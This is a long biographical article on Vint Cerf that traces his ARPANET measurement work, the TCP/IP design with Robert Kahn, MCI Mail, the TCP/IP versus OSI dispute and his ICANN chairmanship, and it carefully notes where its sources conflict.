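# Vint Cerf: his career from the ARPANET and TCP/IP to Google, and how he came to comment on AI

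## Education and work on the ARPANET, 1961–1972

Vinton G. Cerf (born 1943) is an American computer scientist who, with Robert Kahn, designed TCP/IP, the rules that let separate computer networks work as one internet. He has worked for universities, the US Defense Department, a telephone company, a research nonprofit and Google, in these posts:

- June 1965 to March 1967: IBM, Los Angeles, systems engineer
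- March 1967 to October 1972: University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), programmer and graduate student
- November 1972 to August 1976: Stanford University, assistant professor
- September 1976 to September 1982: Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), program manager and later principal scientist
- October 1982 to May 1986: MCI, a long-distance telephone company, vice president of engineering
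- June 1986 to January 1994: Corporation for National Research Initiatives (CNRI), a nonprofit that Kahn founded, vice president
- February 1994 to September 2005: MCI again (for some years under the name WorldCom), senior vice president
- October 2005 to July 2026: Google, vice president and chief internet evangelist

The months listed up to 2005 come from Cerf's *Vita* (2018). The end of the list comes from The News International's *Father of the internet Vint Cerf is retiring from Google* (2026), which reported on July 1 that he would leave the following week.

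Other biographies give different dates for two of these moves. Some say he joined DARPA in 1973. The agency began paying for his research around then through a contract with Stanford, as he explained in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Vinton Cerf* (1990), but he didn't join its staff until the autumn of 1976. The Computer History Museum's short profile, *Vint Cerf*, puts his move to MCI in the "late 1980s", when he was at CNRI. The museum's catalog entry, *Cerf, Vint (Vinton) oral history* (2007), dates his first stay at MCI to 1982 to 1986, which matches the vita. The mistake probably arose because he connected MCI Mail, the email service he had built at MCI, to the internet years later, while he was at CNRI.

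### School, Stanford and IBM

Cerf graduated from Van Nuys High School in Los Angeles in February 1961 and was programming before he started university. According to a Google Cloud timeline, he wrote software that year for the rocket maker Rocketdyne to analyze tests of the F-1 engines for the Apollo moon program. He attended Stanford on a four-year scholarship from Rocketdyne's parent company, later North American Rockwell. He studied mathematics, took every computing class he could find, and graduated in 1965.

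Cerf was tired of school by then and unsure what he wanted to do, so he went to work for IBM. The company planned to send him to Los Alamos to help install a large new computer, but assigned him to QUIKTRAN instead when that service ran into trouble in Los Angeles. QUIKTRAN was a time-sharing service, which let many people use one computer at once. Customers dialed in from their own terminals, typed FORTRAN programs and got answers while they waited. Most computer users at the time handed in a job and came back for the results. Cerf, then about twenty-two, submitted written proposals to change the time-sharing program and the operating system beneath it, and IBM approved them.

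After two years of this, Cerf was interested in operating systems but convinced that he lacked the theory to do serious work on them. Stanford had advised its graduates to continue their studies elsewhere. Cerf had met his wife in Los Angeles and settled there, and Steve Crocker, a friend from high school, was already a graduate student at UCLA. Crocker introduced him to his own adviser, Gerald Estrin, who took Cerf on in 1967.

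Estrin's project, which the defense agency funded, was called Snuper Computer and used one machine to monitor another. The group connected electrical probes to the display lights of the campus's big IBM 360/75. Cerf wrote the software that a second computer, a Sigma 7 from Scientific Data Systems, used to record which instruction the IBM had reached, which input and output channels were busy, and whether it was running or waiting.

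Cerf's doctoral thesis, *Multiprocessors, Semaphores, and a Graph Model of Computation* (Cerf, 1972), stayed close to this kind of question but was not about networks. It describes mathematically how tasks running at the same time on several processors take turns and wait for one another. A semaphore is one way to keep the processors from interfering with each other. It is a shared counter that a program checks before it goes on, so that it waits while another program is using the same piece of memory. A graph model represents a computation as points joined by lines, which show what depends on what.

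### A network for unlike computers

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, dropped the Snuper project around 1968 but had another one planned. It bought computers for the universities it supported, and every year each university asked for a newer and faster one. In the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Vinton (Vint) Cerf* (2015), recorded in 1988, Cerf said that ARPA could not afford a machine for everyone, so it wanted researchers to use each other's machines remotely.

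The obvious ways of doing that were bad. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, suggested a permanent line between every pair of computers. With n sites that takes n(n − 1)/2 lines, so the thirty sites ARPA had in mind would have needed 435, many of them running across the country. Ordinary telephone calls would have needed fewer lines, but people at terminals type in bursts, with pauses to think. The computer would have had to either keep the line open, leaving it idle most of the time, or place a new call for each burst, and calls took too long to set up.

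Packet switching avoids both. It splits the sender's data into small packets, each labeled with its destination address. Packets from many conversations take turns on the same lines, so no line is reserved for a single conversation. At each junction, a switch briefly stores the packet, reads its address and sends it on. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had worked out such a scheme in the early 1960s, and Donald Davies developed the idea independently in Britain. Cerf did not know of Baran's reports at the time, although Baran had once been Estrin's student.

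ARPA asked for bids on such a network, the ARPANET, in the summer of 1968. Cerf and Crocker were consulting for Jacobi Systems, a Santa Monica firm of perhaps fifteen or twenty people, and Cerf wrote a simulation of a packet network for its proposal. Jacobi lost to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Robert Kahn had written the technical part of the bid. The two students still joined the project because their professor Leonard Kleinrock, an expert on the mathematics of queues, had won the job of running its Network Measurement Center at UCLA.

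BBN built the network's switches, which it called Interface Message Processors, or IMPs. Each was a Honeywell minicomputer in a heavy steel case. The first reached UCLA around Labor Day in 1969. By the end of that year there were four, at UCLA, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the University of Utah. Telephone lines carrying 50,000 bits per second connected them.

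The computers that people used, known as hosts, plugged into the IMPs. BBN had specified how the IMPs would route packets among themselves and how a host should hand data to its IMP, but not what the hosts should send each other. That job was left to the UCLA students and their counterparts at the other sites. It was awkward because the hosts came from IBM, Digital Equipment, Honeywell and others, and ran different operating systems, so a program for one would not run on the next. They needed a protocol, an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages, which somebody would then have to program separately for every type of machine.

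Crocker led the effort through the Network Working Group, a loose collection of students and staff. They kept expecting someone with authority to turn up and tell them how to do it, but nobody did. In April 1969 Crocker wrote up some of their thinking as a "Request for Comments". According to Cerf's *How the Internet Came to Be* (1993), he picked that title so that graduate students would not seem to be giving orders. Engineers still publish internet standards in the Request for Comments series. Larry Roberts, who ran the ARPANET project at ARPA, did have authority, and he rejected some of the group's designs and made them start again.

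The result was a host-to-host protocol that became known as the Network Control Protocol (NCP). It let a program on one host open a connection to a program on another. The group kept it separate from the protocols that ran on top of it, which handled remote login, file transfer and, later, email. This layering let programmers replace one layer without rewriting the rest.

Cerf was one of several people who helped write the specifications for NCP, though his later work makes it easy to overstate his share in it. Crocker led the group and argued with Roberts. Jon Postel became the editor of the Requests for Comments and kept the post for decades. Robert Braden, at the campus computer center, wrote the version for UCLA's large IBM machine. Cerf was responsible for the measurement software and the changes it required to the Sigma 7's operating system.

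NCP also relied on the IMPs to deliver everything in the order the host had sent it. On the ARPANET they nearly always did, because they checked and sequenced the traffic between themselves. But Cerf recalled in the 1988 interview that when the network occasionally lost something, NCP stopped working. Kahn, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Kahn* (2006), compared it to a protocol for driving a line printer, where you pressed reset and did it over if the data came out wrong. This design made sense for a single reliable network because it spared every host a lot of programming.

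### Testing the network with Kahn

Kahn came out from BBN to test with Cerf how well his network design performed over real long-distance lines. In 1990 Cerf dated the visit to around October 1969, but when he interviewed Kahn in 2006 he said early 1970. Kahn remembered at least two trips, one to test the first IMP soon after it arrived and another, with his colleague Dave Walden, once all four were running. So they probably met in the autumn of 1969 and did the heavy testing around the turn of the year. The testing took three or four weeks. Kahn would ask for a piece of software, Cerf would write it overnight, and they would run the test the next day.

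Cerf's program on the Sigma 7 started several processes at once that sent artificial traffic into the network. He could set how fast they sent packets, how long the packets were and how many processes competed. The program counted the packets it sent and those that came back, and timed the echoes. To measure activity inside the network, BBN had built tools into the IMPs that could report to UCLA how many packets were waiting for each line and how often an IMP had to resend one. The tools could also track marked packets from one IMP to the next.

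In one set of tests, Cerf and Kahn studied when the IMPs would switch traffic between two routes from UCLA to SRI, the direct line and a path through Santa Barbara. They sent more and more data until the queue for the direct line grew too long, then watched the flow swing to the other route and back, "like a firehose", as Cerf put it in the Charles Babbage Institute's interview. A 50-kilobit line carried at most about 40 kilobits per second of useful data. Using both routes, the network carried more than that, perhaps as much as 70, though Cerf was unsure of the figure twenty years later. He also doubted that this would work in a larger network, where the two streams might meet at a bottleneck further along.

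The more important tests were those that made the network fail. Kahn had arrived with a list of ways he expected it to break, but his colleagues at BBN did not believe these failures would happen. The best known is reassembly lock-up. When a host sent a long message, its IMP cut it into packets, and the receiving IMP held them in memory until it had the full set and could pass the message on. Suppose the receiving IMP has room for eight packets, and four messages of three packets each are on their way to it. If two packets of each arrive first, the memory is full. No message is complete, so the IMP cannot deliver any to free space for the four missing packets, and traffic stops and cannot restart on its own.

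Kahn had seen this lock-up in a simulation before BBN won the contract and had proposed safeguards, but his colleagues overruled him. He recalled that they thought it about as likely as all the oxygen in a room collecting in one corner. The comparison was poor because molecules move independently, while people who want the same computer send data to the same place, often at the same time. At UCLA, Kahn and Cerf produced the lock-up on purpose. Kahn said that BBN still did not accept the measurements until Will Crowther, who had written the IMP's software, ran his own simulation and got the same answer. The company then spent a year rewriting the program.

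That last part comes from Kahn, who told it to a sympathetic interviewer nearly four decades later, after events had proved him right. He was also correcting a draft of Katie Hafner's history of the ARPANET, which had him stumbling on the problem at UCLA. Cerf could not vouch for the arguments inside BBN, but he had already described what happened at UCLA in 1988, 1990 and 1993. Each time he said that Kahn predicted the failures and that the two of them then brought them about.

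The problem was how the switches allocated memory, so faster lines would not have fixed it. BBN could fix it because it controlled every switch, and afterward the hosts could keep relying on the network as NCP required. Kahn was less comfortable with that reliance. While still at BBN, he had begun to think that hosts would one day have to send data over radio links, which routinely lose packets. He thought they would then need a more robust protocol than NCP, and this concern led to TCP/IP.

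### The 1972 demonstration

Meanwhile the protocols were spreading slowly, since each kind of host needed its own version. Late in 1971 Roberts decided people needed a deadline and asked Kahn to organize a public demonstration of the ARPANET at a computer communications conference in Washington in October 1972. Cerf finished his thesis in March 1972 and spent most of the next seven months on the demonstration. He described the work as largely coordination, which meant keeping the mailing lists, finding out who would demonstrate what and when, and following up on unfinished tasks.

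In the basement of the Washington Hilton, the organizers installed an IMP that terminals could connect to directly, along with about fifty terminals of as many different makes as they could get. Visitors could use computers all over the country and try an air traffic simulation, a display of Chinese characters, email, and the UCLA group's live pictures of where the traffic was going. Cerf remembered that telephone engineers, who had been saying packet switching could not work, were stunned. In the same year, the network also carried an exchange between two chatbots.

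Researchers from Britain, France and elsewhere who had built or were planning their own packet networks came to the conference and formed an International Network Working Group to discuss how to connect the networks. Crocker had no time to run it and passed the job to Cerf, who was about to start teaching at Stanford.

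## Designing TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, 1973–1983

Kahn left BBN for DARPA at about the time Cerf went to Stanford. At DARPA, Kahn started two new kinds of packet network, one linking mobile radios and the other using satellites. He wanted people on the radio network to be able to use computers on the ARPANET, which ran over telephone lines, but the networks had little in common.

Radio was the hard part because the paths between vehicle-mounted radios kept changing as the vehicles moved, and packets often never arrived. NCP relied on orderly delivery, so it could not work under these conditions. Satellites added a delay of about a quarter of a second, the time a signal takes to go up and come back down. The networks also ran at different speeds and accepted packets of different sizes.

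According to Technics History (2019), a history blog, Kahn knew a great deal about networks but had no experience of designing protocols in detail, which Cerf had. Kahn made no formal request; Cerf told the Charles Babbage Institute in an interview that Kahn described the problem and asked what they should do about it. Cerf was working on it by June 1973, some months before DARPA gave him a contract. He and Kahn met several times that year, then shut themselves in the Cabana Hyatt hotel in Palo Alto to write up their solution.

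### Why they chose gateways

In *A Protocol For Packet Network Intercommunication*, Cerf and Kahn (1974) wanted to leave the inner workings of each network alone. They ruled out asking every network to change, for example by agreeing on one packet size. That size would have had to be the smallest that any network accepted, and raising it later would have required everyone's consent.

Another possibility was to put a translator at each border between networks to convert one network's host protocol into the next one's. But the protocols were complicated and very different, and it was not clear that a translation always existed. Alternatively, every host could have implemented the protocols of every network it might need to reach, but there was no upper limit on how many that would be.

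Cerf and Kahn decided that all hosts should run one common protocol, regardless of how their own networks worked, and that the connection between networks should do as little as possible. They called this connection a gateway, a computer attached to two networks that appears to each as an ordinary host.

Suppose a program on network A sends a packet to a program on network C, and the only route is through network B. The sending host writes the final address in a standard header, then wraps the packet in network A's format. Network A carries it to the first gateway, which removes the wrapping, reads the address, and wraps the packet again for network B. The second gateway does the same for network C, so each network only has to handle its own format.

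The gateways did not guarantee delivery, so the hosts at the two ends had to detect lost packets and send them again. Every host needed more programming than NCP had required, but the gateways did not have to keep track of connections, and a network could join without first becoming reliable.

A gateway could split a packet that was too big for the next network, but only the receiving host put the pieces back together. One reason was that Cerf and Kahn worried that gateways holding incomplete packets would run out of memory and block each other. The two men had caused this kind of lock-up in the IMPs at UCLA.

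### The 1974 paper, step by step

The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Communications* in May 1974. TCP then stood for "transmission control program", the software on each host that ran the new protocol. The P later came to stand for "protocol". The design had five main parts.

**Addresses.** A destination address consists of an 8-bit number for the network and a 16-bit number for the TCP on that network. Gateways use only the network number until the packet reaches the right network. The receiving TCP uses a separate 16-bit port number to identify which stream of messages the data belongs to, since several programs on a host may be communicating at once.

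TCP treats everything a program sends as one stream and numbers every byte. It cuts the stream into segments and labels each with its length and the number of its first byte, so the receiver can put the segments in order even if they arrive out of order. Cerf and Kahn numbered bytes rather than packets because gateways might cut up the same data differently. One gateway might split a 600-byte packet into two pieces of 300 bytes, and another might split the resent copy into three pieces of 200. The byte numbers let the receiver fit either set into the stream.

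The receiver acknowledges data by replying with the number of the next byte it needs, which confirms that it has everything before that byte. It accepts a segment only after recomputing the checksum, a number calculated from the contents that usually changes if the data is damaged.

If no acknowledgement arrives within a certain time, called the timeout, the sender transmits the data again. Cerf and Kahn did not specify how long the timeout should be; they wanted experiments to determine it. A timeout that is too short produces needless copies, and one that is too long leaves the line idle.

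The receiver gives the sender a flow-control window, which is the number of bytes the sender may send beyond the last acknowledged one. A host running short of memory can shrink this window to slow the sender down.

In this example with invented numbers, a host has bytes 5,000 to 6,199 to send in three 400-byte segments, and the window is 1,200 bytes.

1. The sender transmits bytes 5,000–5,399, 5,400–5,799 and 5,800–6,199. The window is now full, so it has to stop.
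2. The first segment arrives, and the receiver asks for byte 5,400. This moves the window forward, and the sender could now go as far as byte 6,599 if it had more data.
3. The network loses the second segment. The third arrives and the receiver stores it, but asks for byte 5,400 again because that is still the first byte it lacks.
4. The sender's timer runs out, and it resends bytes 5,400–5,799.
5. The receiver now has all three segments and asks for byte 6,200.

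The 1974 design did not require a host to keep the third segment. A host with very little memory could discard it, but the sender would then have to transmit it again too.

### From the paper to working software

The paper was not detailed enough to program from. *Specification of Internet Transmission Control Program* (Cerf, Dalal and Sunshine, 1974), published that December as Request for Comments 675, supplied the details in seventy pages. Yogen Dalal and Carl Sunshine were graduate students in Cerf's group at Stanford.

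They also dealt with a problem the paper had left open. Packets can be delayed in a network, so a host that receives a request to open a connection cannot tell whether it is new or a late copy of an old one. They used a "three-way handshake", which they credited to Ray Tomlinson of BBN. Host A sends the number from which it will count its bytes. Host B acknowledges that number and sends one of its own. Host A then acknowledges B's number, and B accepts the connection only when this reply arrives.

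Dag Belsnes, a Norwegian visitor to the group, proved that three messages left a small risk and that full certainty required five. Cerf and the others thought five was excessive and accepted the risk.

Richard Karp, another of Cerf's friends from high school, wrote the first TCP program at Stanford. Cerf found it hard to get any research done because he had about seventy master's students and spent the rest of his time on proposals and reports. DARPA had tried to hire him a year or two earlier, but he flew in during what he recalled as Washington's worst snowstorm in a decade and went straight home. When the agency asked again in 1976, he accepted.

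Kahn had already started most of the programs that Cerf took over, including packet radio, packet satellite and the internet project. Cerf's job was to get the protocols finished, tested and running at the many places DARPA was funding. The agency wanted this work because armies on the move can't rely on fixed telephone lines. In one later trial, soldiers at Fort Bragg used a packet radio on the tarmac to reach a distant computer that planned how to load vehicles and supplies into aircraft. Planning by hand took days, but the program could produce a new plan in thirty seconds if an aircraft dropped out halfway through loading.

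### Three networks at once

By 1977 DARPA had shown that each of its three kinds of network worked, and SRI had connected its packet radio network to the ARPANET. Cerf wanted to test all three together because, he told The Register (2007), he thought that would be more convincing than testing two. Virginia Strazisar of BBN had written the first gateway software for TCP. She spent months traveling to sites in the United States and Europe to install it, according to the Computer History Museum.

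The test took place on November 22, 1977. Cerf (2009) confirmed the date from his records in *ARPANet anniversary*, a message to a mailing list. A van with a packet radio drove along the Bayshore Freeway south of San Francisco and sent data to a computer at the University of Southern California in Los Angeles. Mountaintop radio relays passed the packets to a gateway. According to The Register, the ARPANET then took them to Norway and London, the satellite network brought them back across the Atlantic to West Virginia, and the ARPANET carried them on to Los Angeles. The packets traveled 88,000 miles, mostly to and from satellites, and the echo took about two seconds.

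According to the Computer History Museum, the packets went through Sweden, but Norway is more likely, since Cerf also named it in 1990. SRI considers this test the first true internet connection, which is reasonable if an internet must join at least three different kinds of network. The test showed only that packets could cross three such networks intact. Hardly anyone was using TCP for daily work yet.

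### The split into TCP and IP

The TCP of 1974 got packets to the right place across several networks and made sure that everything arrived in order. File transfer needs both, but live speech works better if the receiver skips a missing fragment of a word and carries on. TCP instead holds back everything after the fragment until the sender resends it, and by then the listener has heard a gap.

The designers therefore split the protocol in two. The Internet Protocol (IP) handles addresses and moves packets from network to network on a best-effort basis, without checking that they arrive. TCP runs on top of IP in the hosts, where it numbers data, acknowledges it and resends any that is lost. A program for live speech can use IP without TCP, and gateways need only IP to pass packets along.

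*A Protocol for Packet Network Intercommunication*, the company Parallel's page on the history of the 1974 paper, dates the split of TCP into TCP and IP to four years after the paper, which would be 1978. Cerf managed the redesign from DARPA. In an interview reproduced in a mailing-list post, *EXCERPTing from "Ruminating with VINT CERF" interview*, he said a small group had gone through four versions of the design before arriving at one that could support voice and video as well as data. He then spent about five years persuading people to implement it for different operating systems.

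### The changeover of 1983

Most ARPANET hosts had no pressing reason to switch to TCP/IP, since NCP worked well enough on the ARPANET, so DARPA gave them a deadline. In November 1981, *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) required each site to start programming TCP/IP for its own machines by January 1982 and scheduled NCP to go out of service on January 1, 1983. The Defense Department declared TCP/IP its official standard in March 1982, according to the Internet Society (2016).

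For the year in between, hosts that ran only one protocol still had to reach hosts that ran only the other. Postel's plan used relay hosts, which ran both. To copy a file across, a user logged in to a relay, fetched the file with one protocol and sent it on with the other. Postel guessed that the load on the relays would peak around September 1982 and fall as more hosts learned both protocols. He also warned programmers, in capital letters, not to take shortcuts like those in some early versions of TCP, which didn't verify checksums or put segments in order.

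According to a history page from Hochschule Offenburg, a German university, sites that missed the deadline for the change could explain why to Postel, Kahn or Dan Lynch, who usually gave them until the spring. Cerf had left DARPA for MCI the autumn before the change.

### Keeping the design open

Cerf and Kahn never patented TCP/IP. In an October 2026 interview with the podcaster João Tomé, Cerf said the reason was that the American military would need to communicate with its allies, and asked, "Who will our allies be 25 years from now?" (Tomé, 2026, *Vint Cerf on why TCP/IP was never patented*). Nobody knew, so the safest course was to let everyone have the design. Cerf was recalling a decision from half a century earlier, but his account fits the military purpose he described in 1990.

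Openness also slowed the work. Robert Metcalfe of Xerox had joined the design discussions in June 1973, but he grew impatient because Cerf had to repeat the arguments each time somebody new joined. Metcalfe's team of five or six people built a rival protocol, XNS, and had it running before TCP. Xerox kept it secret. Cerf said in 1990 that if the company had published it, everyone might have been using XNS instead.

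### What fell short

The 8-bit network number in the 1974 paper allowed for 256 networks, which Cerf and Kahn thought enough for the foreseeable future. That was plausible when government agencies and telephone companies built the networks, but not once local networks such as Metcalfe's Ethernet let a single office building have its own.

The version of IP that went into service in 1983 used 32-bit addresses, which allowed about 4.3 billion of them. That was far more than before, but fewer than the number of people alive at the time, and the central stock of unassigned addresses ran out in 2011. The newer version, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses. Switching to it has been much harder than the 1983 changeover because no agency can order the whole internet to switch on a given day.

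Security was weak too. The checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters a packet on purpose can calculate a matching checksum. The sending host fills in its own address, and the basic protocol doesn't stop it from giving a false one. Cerf and colleagues considered impostors in 1974 but left each host to check that its own programs were entitled to the connections they used. This works when a few dozen known institutions run all the hosts. The protocol didn't encrypt the data either, so engineers later added encryption in separate protocols.

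### Who deserves the credit

News reports often call Cerf the "father of the internet", and several did when he retired from Google. The label leaves out quite a few other people, including Kahn, who started the project, hired Cerf for it and wrote the paper with him.

Among those who influenced TCP/IP, Louis Pouzin perhaps has the strongest claim to credit. He led CYCLADES, a French research network whose packet service sent each packet independently and left the hosts to put them in order. TCP/IP divides the work the same way. Cerf and Kahn wrote that their window was similar to the one in CYCLADES, and Cerf said in 1990 that he had taken it from Pouzin. Gérard Le Lann, from Pouzin's group, spent a year in Cerf's laboratory. He and Metcalfe each had a large part in the early discussions of TCP. The Computer History Museum's *Inventing the Internet* also lists Donald Davies's laboratory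 in Britain among the influences.

Cerf was open about all of this. The 1974 paper thanks Metcalfe, Pouzin, Davies and four others. It does not thank Le Lann, but it cites a CYCLADES report he helped write, and the specification seven months later lists him in its acknowledgements.

Other people invented, or at least contributed to, most of the separate ideas in TCP/IP. Cerf and Kahn combined those ideas into a design that could connect networks that weren't built to be connected, and Cerf then spent most of a decade getting it specified, programmed and adopted. This was a large achievement, and the claim is easier to defend than one of sole invention.

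Cerf and Kahn have received most of their honors together. They were awarded the US National Medal of Technology in 1997 and the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2005. They also shared the 2004 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for pioneering work on internetworking, including the design and implementation of TCP/IP, and for "inspired leadership in networking". In 2013, they and Pouzin shared the first Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Tim Berners-Lee and Marc Andreessen, who were honored for their work on the World Wide Web. Cerf received the IEEE Medal of Honor in 2023, and Kahn received it in 2024.

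## Commercial service, internet governance and Google, 1982–2026

Cerf left DARPA in the autumn of 1982 because MCI wanted him to build a commercial email service. He moved partly for personal reasons and partly because he wanted to bring commercial email and the internet together, according to James Pelkey's online History of Computer Communications. Email also suited him because he has worn hearing aids since the mid-1950s. According to Google Cloud's timeline, he has often chosen employers that invest in communication that doesn't depend on hearing.

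### MCI Mail

Few people had email in 1983, so Cerf connected MCI Mail to as many other systems as he could to give subscribers more people to write to. They could send messages to customers of other email providers, to fax machines, and to telex, the network of teleprinters that businesses used. MCI would also print a message and mail it to a postal address in a bright orange envelope, overnight if the subscriber wanted. Minitel, the French online service, refused to connect, and Cerf told Tomé that he still doesn't understand why.

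These links made addressing awkward because MCI used addresses several lines long, like those on an envelope, which other email systems couldn't easily handle. Dave Crocker, Steve's younger brother, joined the project in January 1983 as its sixth employee. In Route Fifty's *Remembering MCI Mail* (2007), he recalled spending a whole day thinking about how to make such addresses work.

MCI bought the parts of the system from several vendors. In a mailing-list message, *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Crocker (2026) recalled that Cerf first got all the vendors into one room six months before the public demonstration. Cerf told them they would meet the September deadline, and they narrowly did. The launch came with a $25 million advertising campaign, and the night before, the Hewlett-Packard system that printed the letters stopped working. Its lead programmer was on his honeymoon in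 Las Vegas. Cerf (2026), replying in the same discussion, said he phoned him and the programmer fixed the system in time. A few hours after the demonstration, a backhoe cut the power to the servers in Illinois.

MCI Mail customers paid for each message. *Selling E-Mail to America* (Schwantes, 2014), a business history, treats this as the main difference from email today. MCI stopped supporting the service in 1994 but let it run for about another decade. Crocker said it had almost no influence, though he added that it deeply affected the developers who worked on it.

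### Connecting MCI Mail to the internet

MCI Mail had a larger effect after Cerf left MCI for CNRI in 1986. By then, the main long-distance network of the American internet was NSFNET, funded by the National Science Foundation. NSFNET's acceptable use policy reserved the network for research and education, so a company could not simply start sending its customers' mail over it.

In 1988 Cerf asked the Federal Networking Council, a committee of the agencies that funded the internet's networks, to let him connect MCI Mail to the internet. He wasn't sure federal policy allowed it, but he thought it important to raise the question. The council agreed, and he made the connection in the summer of 1989. A relay computer at CNRI converted mail from each system and sent it to the other.

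CompuServe, Telemail and OnTyme soon got permission too. Customers of these competing services could then write to each other over the internet. In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, Cerf (2015) gave dates for the request and the connection. He conceded in a later message that there had been "some bending" of the policy. In 1992, Congress passed a law opening the NSFNET backbone to commercial traffic.

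The Register's *TechScape* (2005) called Cerf a "one-man lobbying machine" for all this, which goes too far. Three commercial internet providers also started up in 1989, and companies like them grew largely out of regional networks that the National Science Foundation had sponsored. One of the three, in San Diego, wanted to call itself SURFnet, but the name was too close to that of a Dutch network, so the company asked to use Cerf's name instead. He hesitated, worried that the company might make a mess of things, then agreed, and helped launch CERFnet by smashing a plastic bottle of glitter over a router.

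Cerf told Route Fifty that at MCI "we never thought that something could happen like spam." He thought that charging for each message would discourage spam but that no one could enforce such a charge now, because anyone can set up a free mail server.

### TCP/IP against OSI

The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, but most governments expected to use Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a seven-layer set of networking standards that international standards bodies were writing. Governments saw TCP/IP as a nonstandard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015), and most in Europe would not fund work on it.

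The US government also favored OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, compared TCP with TP-4, the OSI protocol that did the same job. It found few differences in what they could do, but still advised the Defense Department to adopt TP-4 alongside TCP at once and eventually to use only OSI. NIST, the federal standards agency, later issued a rule requiring agencies to use a government version of OSI when they bought networking products.

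Cerf thought OSI would not work and considered it the greatest threat to the internet, but he didn't directly attack the OSI rule. In 1990, when he chaired the board that oversaw internet standards, he helped write a memo explaining how agencies could comply with the rule. He later said the memo was meant to let agencies keep using TCP/IP indefinitely while OSI products matured.

Cerf was the founding president of the Internet Society from January 1992 to June 1995. The engineers who wrote internet standards had depended on US government money and had no legal body behind them until the society provided one. It also promoted the internet abroad, where opposition was stronger.

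The standards board caused an uproar that summer by proposing to base the next version of IP on an OSI protocol. At the engineers' next meeting, Cerf, who usually wears a three-piece suit, stripped down to a T-shirt that read "IP on Everything". The board withdrew the proposal.

Cerf has also taken credit for the government review that ended the OSI requirement. According to The Register, he wrote to NIST, which set up a committee that chose TCP/IP. He was less sure in *GOSIP & compliance* (Cerf, 2022). He dated the letter to 1992 but said he had found no correspondence to confirm it and might be misremembering.

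The official record differs on both who requested the review and what the panel decided. NIST's press release *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility* (October 1993) names the Office of Management and Budget as the requester. Cerf may have written a letter that helped prompt the request, but no evidence of one has turned up. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), the panel reported in May 1994 that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs and that agencies should choose for themselves. A Federal Register notice (1995) removed the requirement to buy OSI.

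That was enough for TCP/IP to win, because agencies had already spent heavily on it and could buy more products for it. According to IEEE Spectrum (2013), OSI had looked inevitable in the mid-1980s but had nearly stalled by the early 1990s. Einar Stefferud, a TCP/IP supporter, called OSI "a beautiful dream" and said TCP/IP was the working version of it.

### Back at MCI

MCI rehired Cerf in 1994 to help it get into the internet business. He worked on designing its data networks and later on its technology strategy. In *Net Cerfing*, a 1998 interview in MIT Technology Review, he said he aimed to weave the telephone system and the internet together until nobody could tell them apart. The two already shared fiber-optic lines but did not yet work together as one service.

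Most telephone calls now travel as internet packets, but MCI gained little from being early. Regulators made it sell its internet business before they let it merge in 1998 with WorldCom, which had a large internet business of its own. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an enormous accounting fraud. Prosecutors never accused Cerf of any part in the fraud. The company came out of bankruptcy under the MCI name.

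Toward the end of Cerf's time at MCI, anti-spam campaigners criticized him because the company provided internet addresses to Send-Safe, which sold spam software. The software sent messages through computers that criminals had taken over without the owners' knowledge. Spamhaus, a group that tracks spammers, had more entries for MCI on its block list than for any other internet provider.

MCI refused to cut off Send-Safe, even though Send-Safe's program had little use except to send spam through hijacked machines. The best argument for MCI's position is that selling a program is different from sending spam with it, and that network companies should be slow to judge what their customers sell. Cerf worked on corporate strategy, so he probably didn't handle such complaints himself, but he was MCI's best-known engineer.

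### What ICANN decides

In 1999, while still at MCI, Cerf joined the board of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and address numbers. He chaired the board from November 2000 to November 2007 and was not paid for his service.

People use names such as example.org, but packets need numerical addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates one into the other. No single computer holds the whole list, so a lookup goes in steps:

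1. A computer looking for www.example.org asks a root server, which replies with the addresses of the servers for .org.
2. A .org server replies with the address of the server for example.org.
3. That server supplies the address of the website.

The user's internet provider usually sends the queries and stores the results for a while, so it doesn't have to repeat every step each time.

Each domain name ending, or top-level domain, has one registry, which keeps the master list of names with that ending. VeriSign, an American company, is the registry for .com and .net. Other companies, called registrars, sell the names to the public.

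Jon Postel, the editor of the Requests for Comments, had coordinated much of this under government contracts. In 1998 the Clinton administration handed the job to ICANN, a new private corporation, though the US Commerce Department still had to approve changes to the root until 2016.

ICANN decides which domain name endings exist, who runs each one and on what terms, and which registrars may sell names under many of them. It also hands out large blocks of addresses to regional organizations, which pass them on to network operators. It can't take down a web page or disconnect anyone. But its contracts are worth a lot of money, and a new ending is of little use without ICANN's approval because most computers won't find it.

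### The elected directors

ICANN's decisions affected everyone who used the internet, so its founders had to decide who would choose its directors. The original plan gave internet users nine of the nineteen seats. The board cut this to five for the first election, one for each region of the world, and kept four of its original appointed directors in the other four.

The vote took place online in October 2000, just before Cerf became chairman. About 76,000 people completed registration and about 34,000 voted. North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN. Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

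Supporters of elections argued that ICANN was making public policy and should answer to the public. Industry groups already chose half the board, and without elected directors users would have had no vote. Opponents replied that 34,000 voters couldn't speak for hundreds of millions of users, and that a company or a government could capture a seat by signing up its own people. Only about 130 people voted in Africa. ICANN also had no good way to check who was behind an email address, and a worldwide election was expensive.

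In 2001, a committee led by Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, proposed a compromise in which domain name owners would elect six directors, since registration records gave at least some evidence of the owners' identities. A separate group of academics and nonprofits wanted users to elect half the board.

In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued instead that the organization was too weak and too caught up in procedure to do its job, and proposed letting governments name a third of the directors. The board, which Cerf chaired, rejected both ideas. New bylaws that took effect in December 2002 ended public elections and let a nominating committee fill eight of the fifteen voting seats. Users got an advisory committee that could send a non-voting representative to board meetings.

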